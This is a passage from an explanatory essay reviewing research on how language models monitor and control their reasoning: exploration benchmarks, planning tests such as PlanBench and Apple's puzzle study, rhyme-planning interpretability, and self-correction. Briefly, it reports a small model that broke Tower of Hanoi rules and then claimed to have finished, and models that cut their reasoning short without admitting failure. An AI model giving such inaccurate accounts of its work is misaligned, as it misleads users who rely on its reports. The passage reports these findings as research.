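The researchers analysed 192,212 traces, which they attribute to 18 models. Sixteen text models produced most of them, on 10,597 problems, and one audio model produced 4,660. The eighteenth "model" is a set of 18,000 traces about images from a published collection. The collection's creators wrote some of these traces from templates and had other models refine them. About three-quarters of the problems were algorithmic exercises or factual recall, and only 557 were ill-structured.

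To compare models directly with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no expertise. Ten were well-structured story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were ill-structured case analyses. People recruited online thought aloud while solving them, which gave 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen of the text models each solved every problem once, giving 450 traces.

GPT-4.1 then scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length:

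adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(words in the trace)

The median trace had 368 words. A score of 2 in a trace of 1,000 words becomes about 1.71.

### How people and models differed

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After the adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. The main exceptions were context awareness and self-awareness, both metacognitive controls, which were more common in people.

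People and models differed more in how their reasoning changed between story problems and case analyses:

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |

People monitored their reasoning about as much on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones, while models monitored theirs much less on the ill-structured ones. Li and colleagues conclude that people direct their reasoning more closely when they are uncertain, whereas models do so when an answer can be checked, possibly because they were trained on verifiable rewards. Strategy selection doesn't fit this pattern, since models wrote more about which approach to take on the ill-structured problems, and the increase was larger than in people. The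 models seem to have considered which approach to take, then paid less attention to whether it was working.

Logical coherence also differed less between right and wrong answers in models than in people. In people, it averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. In models, the difference was only 0.17. A model's reasoning can read smoothly even when it leads to a wrong answer, whereas a person whose reasoning is failing tends to sound confused. Some participants said outright that they were bad at this kind of problem.

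The models' incorrect traces contained less checking than their correct ones. Verification averaged 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones, while evaluation averaged 1.06 in correct traces and 0.46 in incorrect ones. Looking for missing checks might therefore help a reader catch some failures that are hard to notice in smooth prose. These figures don't establish that more checking would have prevented the errors, because they combine all three types of problem. If models made more mistakes on case analyses, where they check less anyway, the same difference would appear.

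### Whether less checking means less control

The models' monitoring fell sharply partly because it started high on story problems. Across the three problem types, evaluation averaged 0.94 in models and 0.61 in people. If diagnosis problems fall between the other two types, the models' evaluation score on case analyses was between 0.46 and 0.70, compared with about 0.57 for people. Under the same assumption, verification scores on case analyses were 0.16 to 0.42 for models and 0.30 to 0.36 for people. So on ill-structured problems, models may have checked their reasoning about as much as people did. They differed more from people on story problems, where it is easy to redo a calculation and the models checked a lot.

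Verifying less in a case analysis could be sensible, because there is often no definite standard to check a step against. Evaluating less is harder to defend, since no final check will reveal that the whole approach was wrong. But the amount of evaluation is a poor measure of control. A model that evaluated its approach once, at the right moment, and then changed it would have better control than one that evaluated it in every paragraph and never changed anything.

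The comparison between people and models also has problems, since people spoke their reasoning and models wrote it. Li and colleagues note that people thinking aloud leave out steps they have practised often, which would make most elements look rarer in people than they are. If so, it is more striking that self-awareness was still more common in people.

A more mundane possible explanation is the wording of the problems. One problem begins with "you" feeling hurt because a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant answered that prompt replies were important to them personally, and GPT-4.1 labelled this self-awareness. This is a kind of self-awareness, but it has little to do with knowing the limits of one's reasoning. The model Olmo-3-7B treated the same text as a user's description of a situation, which is a natural way for a chatbot to read it.

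GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were correct. If it is biased towards a certain style of reasoning, it could both find more elements in traces written in that style and mark their answers higher. Such a bias would matter most for problems with no fixed answer, so it could especially affect another of the study's findings, that the presence of elements was 2.4 times as strongly associated with success on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones.

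By that judge's standard, people got only 507 of their 1,346 answers right (38%), while the reported averages imply that models got about 80% right. The comparison is probably unfair to people, because GPT-4.1 compared their spoken answers with written reference answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the references for open-ended problems. Still, if the models had much worse control over their reasoning on these 30 problems, it doesn't seem to have lowered their scores much.

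The 15 models in the comparison were also open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the current frontier. A reasoning trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer. The study is good evidence that these models *write* less about their progress when a problem is ill-structured, but weaker evidence that they control their reasoning less than people do.

### Solving a problem before understanding it

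Li and colleagues also studied the order in which elements appeared. For each type of problem, they built a "typical" order by starting with the element that most often came first, then repeatedly following the most common link to a new element, up to a total of seven. They built a "successful" order in the same way, but chose the elements and links most strongly associated with right answers. Their measure of association was based on

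log [P(link and right answer) / (P(link) × P(right answer))],

which is positive when the link and a right answer occur together more often than they would by chance.

On algorithmic and diagnosis problems, the models tended to start building a solution straight away (forward chaining), but the traces that succeeded first picked out the features and constraints that mattered (selective attention). Schoenfeld found much the same difference between his students and the mathematician he recorded.

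Forward chaining came first more often than any other element, but in only 36% of the algorithmic traces and 45% of the diagnosis traces. The orders are also composites, so perhaps no single trace follows one from start to finish.

On the ten case analyses, the typical order for models began with logical coherence, sequential organisation and selective attention, and didn't include forward chaining. So the evidence that models rush into a solution comes mainly from the more structured problems, even though working out what the problem is matters most for ill-structured ones.

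### The guidance experiment

If models have the right skills but use them in the wrong order, telling them the order should help. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful order for each type of problem into written instructions, which they put before the problem. For a dilemma, the instructions were to isolate the competing values, then build up the possible resolutions, and then examine the decisive details and check for consistency.

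They tested 15 models on 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Each model had originally answered half of its problems correctly and half incorrectly, so the experiment could detect both corrected answers and new errors. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the models grouped by their accuracy without guidance.

| Models | All types | Ill-structured | Dilemmas |
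|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The weakest models lost accuracy overall, and DeepScaleR-1.5B had the largest loss, 13.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving a problem is itself demanding. Results also varied widely by problem type. One weak model gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems but lost 22.7 on well-structured ones. The strongest group gained only 2.0 points on design problems and lost 4.0 on logic puzzles.

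Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use on their own. That would support the second reading of the evidence, that models have strategic control but seldom use it unless prompted. But the guidance already contained most of the strategic decisions. Another model, o4-mini, had identified the type of problem, the researchers' analysis had chosen the approach, and Claude had explained how to carry it out. The result shows that the stronger models could follow a good approach, but not that they could have chosen it themselves.

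The guidance may also have supplied content for the answers. The prompt for dilemmas was the longest, at 1,215 words, compared with 344 for story problems. It included instructions to look for affected parties, hard constraints, uncertainties and irreversible consequences, and to consider a broad range of responses. That checklist could lead to fuller answers even if the model controlled its reasoning no better than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers for problems without a known answer, so the guidance may have made the models' answers more like its own. Both concerns apply most to dilemmas, which had the largest gain.

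These concerns can't easily explain the whole gain, since the strongest models also improved by 7.2 points on story problems, which usually have a definite answer. But the experiment only compared guidance with no guidance. A better test would also try the same instructions in a scrambled order, and instructions meant for a different type of problem. If the scrambled version worked just as well, the gain would have come from the checklist and not from better control over the order of reasoning.

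### Learning by experiment

In all these problems, the model has the relevant information from the start. In an unfamiliar environment, it also has to decide what to find out, so a poor approach leaves it with poor evidence. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark that tests this. Its 43 small grid worlds include simple games and simulations of things like plant growth, and each has its own hidden rules.

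Each test has two phases. First, the player explores the world with no goal or score. The player can click on cells, press arrow keys, do nothing for a step or reset the world to its starting state, and decides when to move on. Then comes one of three tasks, whose general form the player already knows:

- predicting the hidden part of a picture, from six options
- spotting when one of the world's rules has changed
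- reaching a target arrangement without being able to reset

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Humans scored higher in every environment and on every type of task. More expensive models did steadily better in 25 of the environments but not in the other 18, which Warrier and colleagues take as a sign that extra computing power won't fix all of the models' weaknesses. (This compares five different models, so it says little about what would happen if one model thought for longer.)

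Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how people and models experiment. A reset lets a player repeat the same actions with one change and see what difference it makes. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. When models did reset, they were less likely than people to repeat what they had just done. On a measure of how much of the earlier sequence reappeared in the same order, people averaged 0.637 and the models between 0.188 and 0.360. People's actions also became more predictable as they explored, which suggests they moved from trying things at random to testing particular ideas.

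The paper's other explanation is poor belief revision. Models sometimes recognised that test observations contradicted a rule they had inferred earlier, but still used the old rule for their prediction. In those cases, the models monitored their reasoning successfully but failed to control it. According to The Stack, an earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that reasoning models "cannot determine when or how to revise what they have learned". The revised version treats the link between resets and better learning as a conjecture that needs further experiments.

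The size of the gap is also doubtful. About 20 people tried each problem, and the "human" score was the 80th percentile of their results, so five successes out of 20 are enough for a full score on a pass-or-fail task. Each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because some online participants don't try very hard. That concern is reasonable, but the measure compares models with good performers rather than typical ones.

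The statistics on resetting and waiting are also less informative about exploration than they look, because they count only distinct actions. Clicking on 30 different cells counts as 30 actions, while resetting 30 times counts as one. Resetting and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions, and together made up less than 7% of each model's, but this could mean only that models clicked on more different cells. The measure of repeated sequences is better evidence that people experimented more systematically.

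### What newer models do

There don't seem to be any published AutumnBench scores for newer models, but progress has been fast on a similar benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into games with no stated rules or goal, and compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, December 2025) tested a program that mapped the states it had visited and explored systematically, without learning anything. The program solved a median of 30 of 52 preview levels, far better than agents based on frontier language models. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap between people and AI partly to limits in exploration, revising hypotheses and planning.

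By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's own harness, it scored 99.9% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special setup of this kind (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from the harness making decisions for the model and how much from giving it better access to its notes. But even the 62.7% score is hard to reconcile with the view that models can't explore an unfamiliar world or revise their ideas about it.

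The AI critic Gary Marcus called the system impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. His concern is fair, because it is clear when a game level has been solved, which is usually not true of an ill-structured problem.

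A high score also doesn't show how a model chose its experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how 13 models chose theirs. Each model had to find which variables directly affect an outcome Y, with a limited budget for observations and experiments. The variables had random names, so real-world knowledge didn't help.

An experiment can mislead if it doesn't hold other variables fixed. Suppose that raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises Y by 3. Raising A by 1 then raises Y by 2 × 3 = 6, even if A has no direct effect on Y. To find out that A has no direct effect, the model has to change A while holding B fixed and see that Y stays the same.

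When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With data from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in 9. When it designed its own experiments, it rarely ran a controlled one. It ran none in 15 further cases where the researchers had shown it the full causal structure and asked only for the size of each effect. A budget 125 times as large raised accuracy from 17% to 78%, but in the main version of the task the model still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts and mostly ran more tests of the same flawed kind. This supports Warrier and colleagues' view that models can fail because they collect the wrong evidence, even when they can interpret the right evidence.

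Other models did choose controlled experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and reached 100% accuracy. Liu and colleagues also gave a written five-step procedure to three models that otherwise never ran controlled experiments. All three then ran them and reached accuracies of 87%, 73% and 40%.

The researchers conclude from this that instructions can give a model the behaviour but not the capability. That is a little too strong, since two other models that ran controlled experiments without being told to reached only 60% and 53%, lower than two of the models that were given instructions. Controlled experiments are also a standard scientific method, so Astra showed that it could recognise when a known approach was needed, which is easier than devising a new one.

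## Planning several steps ahead

A sound approach can still fail if its steps come in the wrong order. Planning means choosing an action based on its later consequences, including which further actions it will allow or rule out.

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. You can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The obvious first move is to put B on C, because that completes half of the goal at once. But A is now under both of the other blocks, and freeing it means taking B off again, so this route takes five moves. The short solution takes three: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. Its first move completes no part of the goal, so anyone who judges moves by their immediate results will miss it. (AI researchers have used this problem, the "Sussman anomaly", since the 1970s.)

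A student can give a correct answer without planning. She might remember the three moves from a textbook, or follow a list someone else wrote, which requires keeping track of the blocks but not choosing between moves.

A model can also write something that only looks like a plan. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, the shortest solution takes 127 moves. The model broke the rules on its 23rd move, and about 40 steps later it wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg.

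Changing the problem slightly helps distinguish planning from recall. If all three blocks start on the table, putting B on C becomes the right first move. A model that has only memorised one answer will get one of the two versions wrong.

### PlanBench and harder tests

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues developed PlanBench in 2022 to test planning in language models. It includes 600 block-stacking problems from a family called Blocksworld. Models did poorly for two years, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) calls progress in that period "surprisingly slow". The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems, according to The Decoder, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 97.8%.

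The benchmark also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but keeps the same rules. On this version, o1 solved 52.8% of the problems, and ordinary models solved almost none. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions, would do equally well on both versions.

The drop shows that models relied on the meanings of the words, but it doesn't prove that they were recalling solutions. Familiar words also make it easier to keep track of what is where, and most people would make more mistakes if "pick up" became "qzx". In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the words in the same 40 problems. The success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The additional failures came from badly formed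 or impossible moves. Losing track of what is where would explain these about as well as failing to recall solutions.

PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks, based on a 2023 planning competition. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro from a 2026 revision of the paper.

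| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

So the claim that language models can't solve planning problems is out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents an earlier version of these results as PlanBench scores, though the problems are different from PlanBench's and much harder.

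Recall might still explain part of the success, but probably not most of it. In its traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the random names, for example by working out that a grid with things to push was the game Sokoban. If it had relied mainly on recognition, the random names should have hurt it far more on the four types it never recognised. It solved seven fewer problems with the random names in each group (down from 104 to 97 where it recognised the type, and from 141 to 134 where it didn't).

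A better objection is that some of these problems need little foresight. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, and it solves the three-block problem even if the model doesn't notice the trap. A model that follows it may have looked no more than one move ahead. Finding the *shortest* plan is much harder, and classical planners are still far better at it.

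*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found something closer to planning in Gemini 3.0 Pro. In its trace, the model listed the blocks it had to remove to reach each block it needed, then dealt with them one by one. However, the evidence comes only from summaries of the trace.

### Failures that remain

Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest results were in Sokoban, where it solved 15 of 45 problems, and in Rovers, a set of planetary exploration problems, where it solved 16. The best classical planners solved 22 in Sokoban and 34 in Rovers. Sokoban is a good test of foresight because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. But even the best classical planner solved fewer than half of the Sokoban problems, so this weakness isn't unique to language models.

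Results also vary a lot between models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on PlanBench in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. I am cautious about the GPT-5.4 figure.

It implies that GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% across four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan, so it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

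Hidden information causes more trouble. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent stacked blocks and could try again when a plan failed. It completed eight of ten basic tasks, and six of ten when it couldn't see all the blocks. That difference is too small to mean much. But with some blocks hidden, the agent also needed about three attempts per task instead of one, and more than five times as many tokens.

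### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known case against planning in reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
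| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, most of the drop in accuracy came at three pairs.

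The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles got larger, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, their reasoning got shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a basic limit on how well these models can use extra thinking.

Giving up early on a hopeless puzzle can be sensible, but a model that did so should have admitted that it couldn't finish. The experiment was badly suited to detecting such admissions because the researchers analysed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. They may therefore have excluded responses that openly declined.

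Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to follow it. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers present this as a further weakness, and it is one, but it also weakens the case that the collapse was a failure to plan. If the models' problem had been choosing the right moves, the algorithm should have helped. The result suggests that they were losing track while carrying out a long procedure.

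A small error rate per move can make accuracy drop sharply as puzzles get longer, even if the model is equally good at every move. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *m* moves without an error is *p*ᵐ. In the Tower of Hanoi, 99% accuracy per move gives a 73% chance of success with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven (127 moves), 8% with eight (255 moves) and practically zero with ten (1,023 moves).

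A constant error rate per move can't fully explain these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same place on average. The River Crossing failures fit even worse, because 99% accuracy per move would give a 90% chance of completing 11 moves. Shojaee's team suspects that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, the models' success with the Tower of Hanoi depended a good deal on familiarity, and River Crossing is the better evidence of weak planning.

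### The replies to Apple

Critics quickly pointed out that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were impossible to answer within the token limit. With 15 disks, the solution has 32,767 moves of three numbers each, so the list alone would need at least 98,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The prompt made this worse by requiring models to write out the complete list for every solution they considered.

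In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks but defended the rest. They note that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with at most eight disks to avoid that limit, and still found that performance collapsed at seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. So output limits explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not where the collapse began.

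A second criticism was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so the original test marked models wrong for failing to solve them. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The early collapse at three pairs still stands, because that puzzle has a solution.

The third reply was to let the models write a program. Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a function that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move is trivial to choose.

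That argument is right, but the program doesn't show planning either. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably reply that models have probably seen the standard solution, which is in many textbooks. The Tower of Hanoi is not a very good test of looking ahead, because writing the program tests recall and listing the moves mostly tests execution.

AI models are still weak at carrying out long procedures without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first part of a hidden logical formula and asked for the next term, which the models could work out from examples after cancelling the effects of the known terms. As the known part grew, accuracy collapsed in both small and frontier models, but it held up when the models could write and run code. Every test started from a correct partial solution, so earlier mistakes can't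 explain the collapse, and the models didn't have to choose a route to the answer.

Even so, newer models can solve problems well beyond the sizes in the Apple study. GPT-5-mini, without help, solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems of various sizes that La Malfa and colleagues gave it. In the competition problems, GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. The reasoning may also shrink only in particular models or on particular puzzles, since *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's thinking grew in proportion to the plan's complexity.

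### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

All of this evidence comes from what models write, but looking inside a model can show whether a later step influences an earlier one. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

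"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completed a rhyming poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that led to "habit". When they injected an unrelated word such as "green", it often wrote a different line that ended naturally in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The intervention on the carrot poem worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model had settled on its target there.

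This is good evidence of planning in the sense defined above, because the choice of early words depended on a later one. But the researchers found such activations in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their method had missed the planning.

Later studies differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the target word early, from backward planning, in which the model chooses the intervening words to lead to it.

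*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward part in Qwen-3 models. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme changed the last word and some of the words before it. But when the researchers removed the last word and let the model finish the line without steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words in between had apparently done little to lead towards the new ending.

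In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models. But when they swapped activations between runs to see which ones the models used, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The others continued to depend on the rhyming word in the first line. Finding a future word in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it to plan. This objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's result, because Anthropic changed the activations and saw the line change, but the result shouldn't be extended to every model.

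### Foresight or habit

Even real lookahead needn't involve strategy. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and a poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" picks the earlier words to fit. A model that works out the likely rhyme before the line begins will predict the whole line better, so training reinforces this. The lookahead might then run automatically in every couplet, much as a fluent speaker says "an" before "elephant" without deciding to think ahead.

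Strategic control would require the model to look further ahead when that is worth the effort, and to drop a plan that is going badly. The rhyme experiments don't test either ability. The presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" suggests the model had more than one candidate rhyme, but not that it compared them.

A variation on the block problem could test whether a model has strategic control over its planning. Researchers could give the model pairs of puzzles with the same goal and the same tempting first move, which is a trap in one puzzle and correct in the other. They would use invented names and rules to make recall less useful, and slightly penalize each token of thinking. In half the pairs, the model could undo any move, so falling into the trap would waste only two moves. In the other half, any block it placed on another would stick permanently, and the same mistake would lose the game.

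If lookahead is just a habit, a model should look about equally far ahead in both halves of the test. A model with strategic control should look further ahead before its first move when mistakes are permanent, and use fewer tokens when they are easy to undo. The length of the reasoning trace would be a rough measure of this. A better test would be to find where the model represents the blocked tower, change that representation before the first move, and see whether the move changes, as Anthropic did with rhymes.

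A sceptic could reply that the model has only learned another habit, that of taking care when moves are permanent. The invented rules help test this objection, because a habit tied to familiar situations should transfer poorly to them. But if the adjustment kept working under new rules and new penalties, it would be hard to say what the model still lacked. A chess player's foresight also comes from years of practice, which doesn't prove that she isn't planning.

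## Finding and correcting their own mistakes

A student who finishes an exam early can check her answers. To gain marks this way, she has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty line, fix it, and leave her correct answers alone. Noticing and finding the error are monitoring. Fixing it is mostly object-level skill, since she has to redo the algebra correctly. Leaving correct answers alone takes both monitoring and control, because a second look can make a correct answer seem doubtful.

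One model can be better than another at finding its mistakes but worse at correcting them, since recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't help a model recall the right one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked two open models trivia questions, then asked whether their answers were right. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 49.6% of its errors and confirmed 95.0% of its right answers, while Gemma 3 27B identified 30.8% of its errors. But when Qwen changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 27.4% of the time, compared with about 34% for Gemma.

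A model's own guess about where it made an error can make it less likely to correct that error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors when it simply tried again, but only 15.5% when it was also given its guess.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. On review, it flags 40% of its 30 errors and corrects half of those, which adds 6 points. If it also flags 10% of its right answers and changes half of those to wrong ones, it loses 3.5 points and ends at 72.5. If it instead flags 20% of its right answers, it loses 7 points and ends at 69, which is lower than its score before the review.

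In general,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h,

where *a* is the accuracy before the review, *r* is the share of wrong answers that become right, and *h* is the share of right answers that become wrong. A review therefore helps only if r / h is greater than a / (1 − a). At 70% accuracy, the model must be more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as likely. Reviews get riskier as models improve, even if neither rate gets worse.

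*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies this formula to 29 open-weight models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers but spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17.4% accuracy and the larger one at 89.3%.

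I doubt that the 25.5-point gain reflects much self-correction. The model started at 17.4%, while an older Llama model of the same size got 80.7% on GSM8K in another study. That gap suggests a problem with the first prompt or its scoring, and the review may simply have given the model a fairer attempt.

Zhang also tried five ways of asking for a review of the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and the wordings that pushed harder for a change did more harm than good.

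*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) let models keep revising each answer until they judged it correct. This fixed more answers than it broke, but with each round the models got worse at recognising the right answers that remained. Part of this decline is expected, because the right answers that a model recognises leave the process early.

### Early results without outside feedback

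In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their reasoning by criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Without this help, reviewing their own answers never made any of the four tested models more accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

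When the researchers did use the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Luck could explain most of that. Each question had five options, and the model got up to two more tries. Guessing among the options it hadn't yet picked would fix half of its errors and bring its score to 87.9%. (Proof checkers and software tests are a more legitimate form of outside feedback, since they can reject a bad answer without anyone knowing the right one.)

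Huang and colleagues also compared debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among independent responses. Using nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

These results were a useful correction to the early optimism. But they come from models that developers had not trained to revise their reasoning at length, so they don't establish how reasoning models behave.

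### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error in its answer may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but not try. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continued. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence appeared as its own answer, it ended its response without correcting the error.

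Tsui's measure compares the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in own text) / P(right answer | error in user's text).

The average blind spot for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. This means that they recovered only about a third as often when the error was in their own text, not that they missed 64.5% of errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, with no extra training. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer on each of Tsui's three sets of questions.

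| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| User's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Own text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

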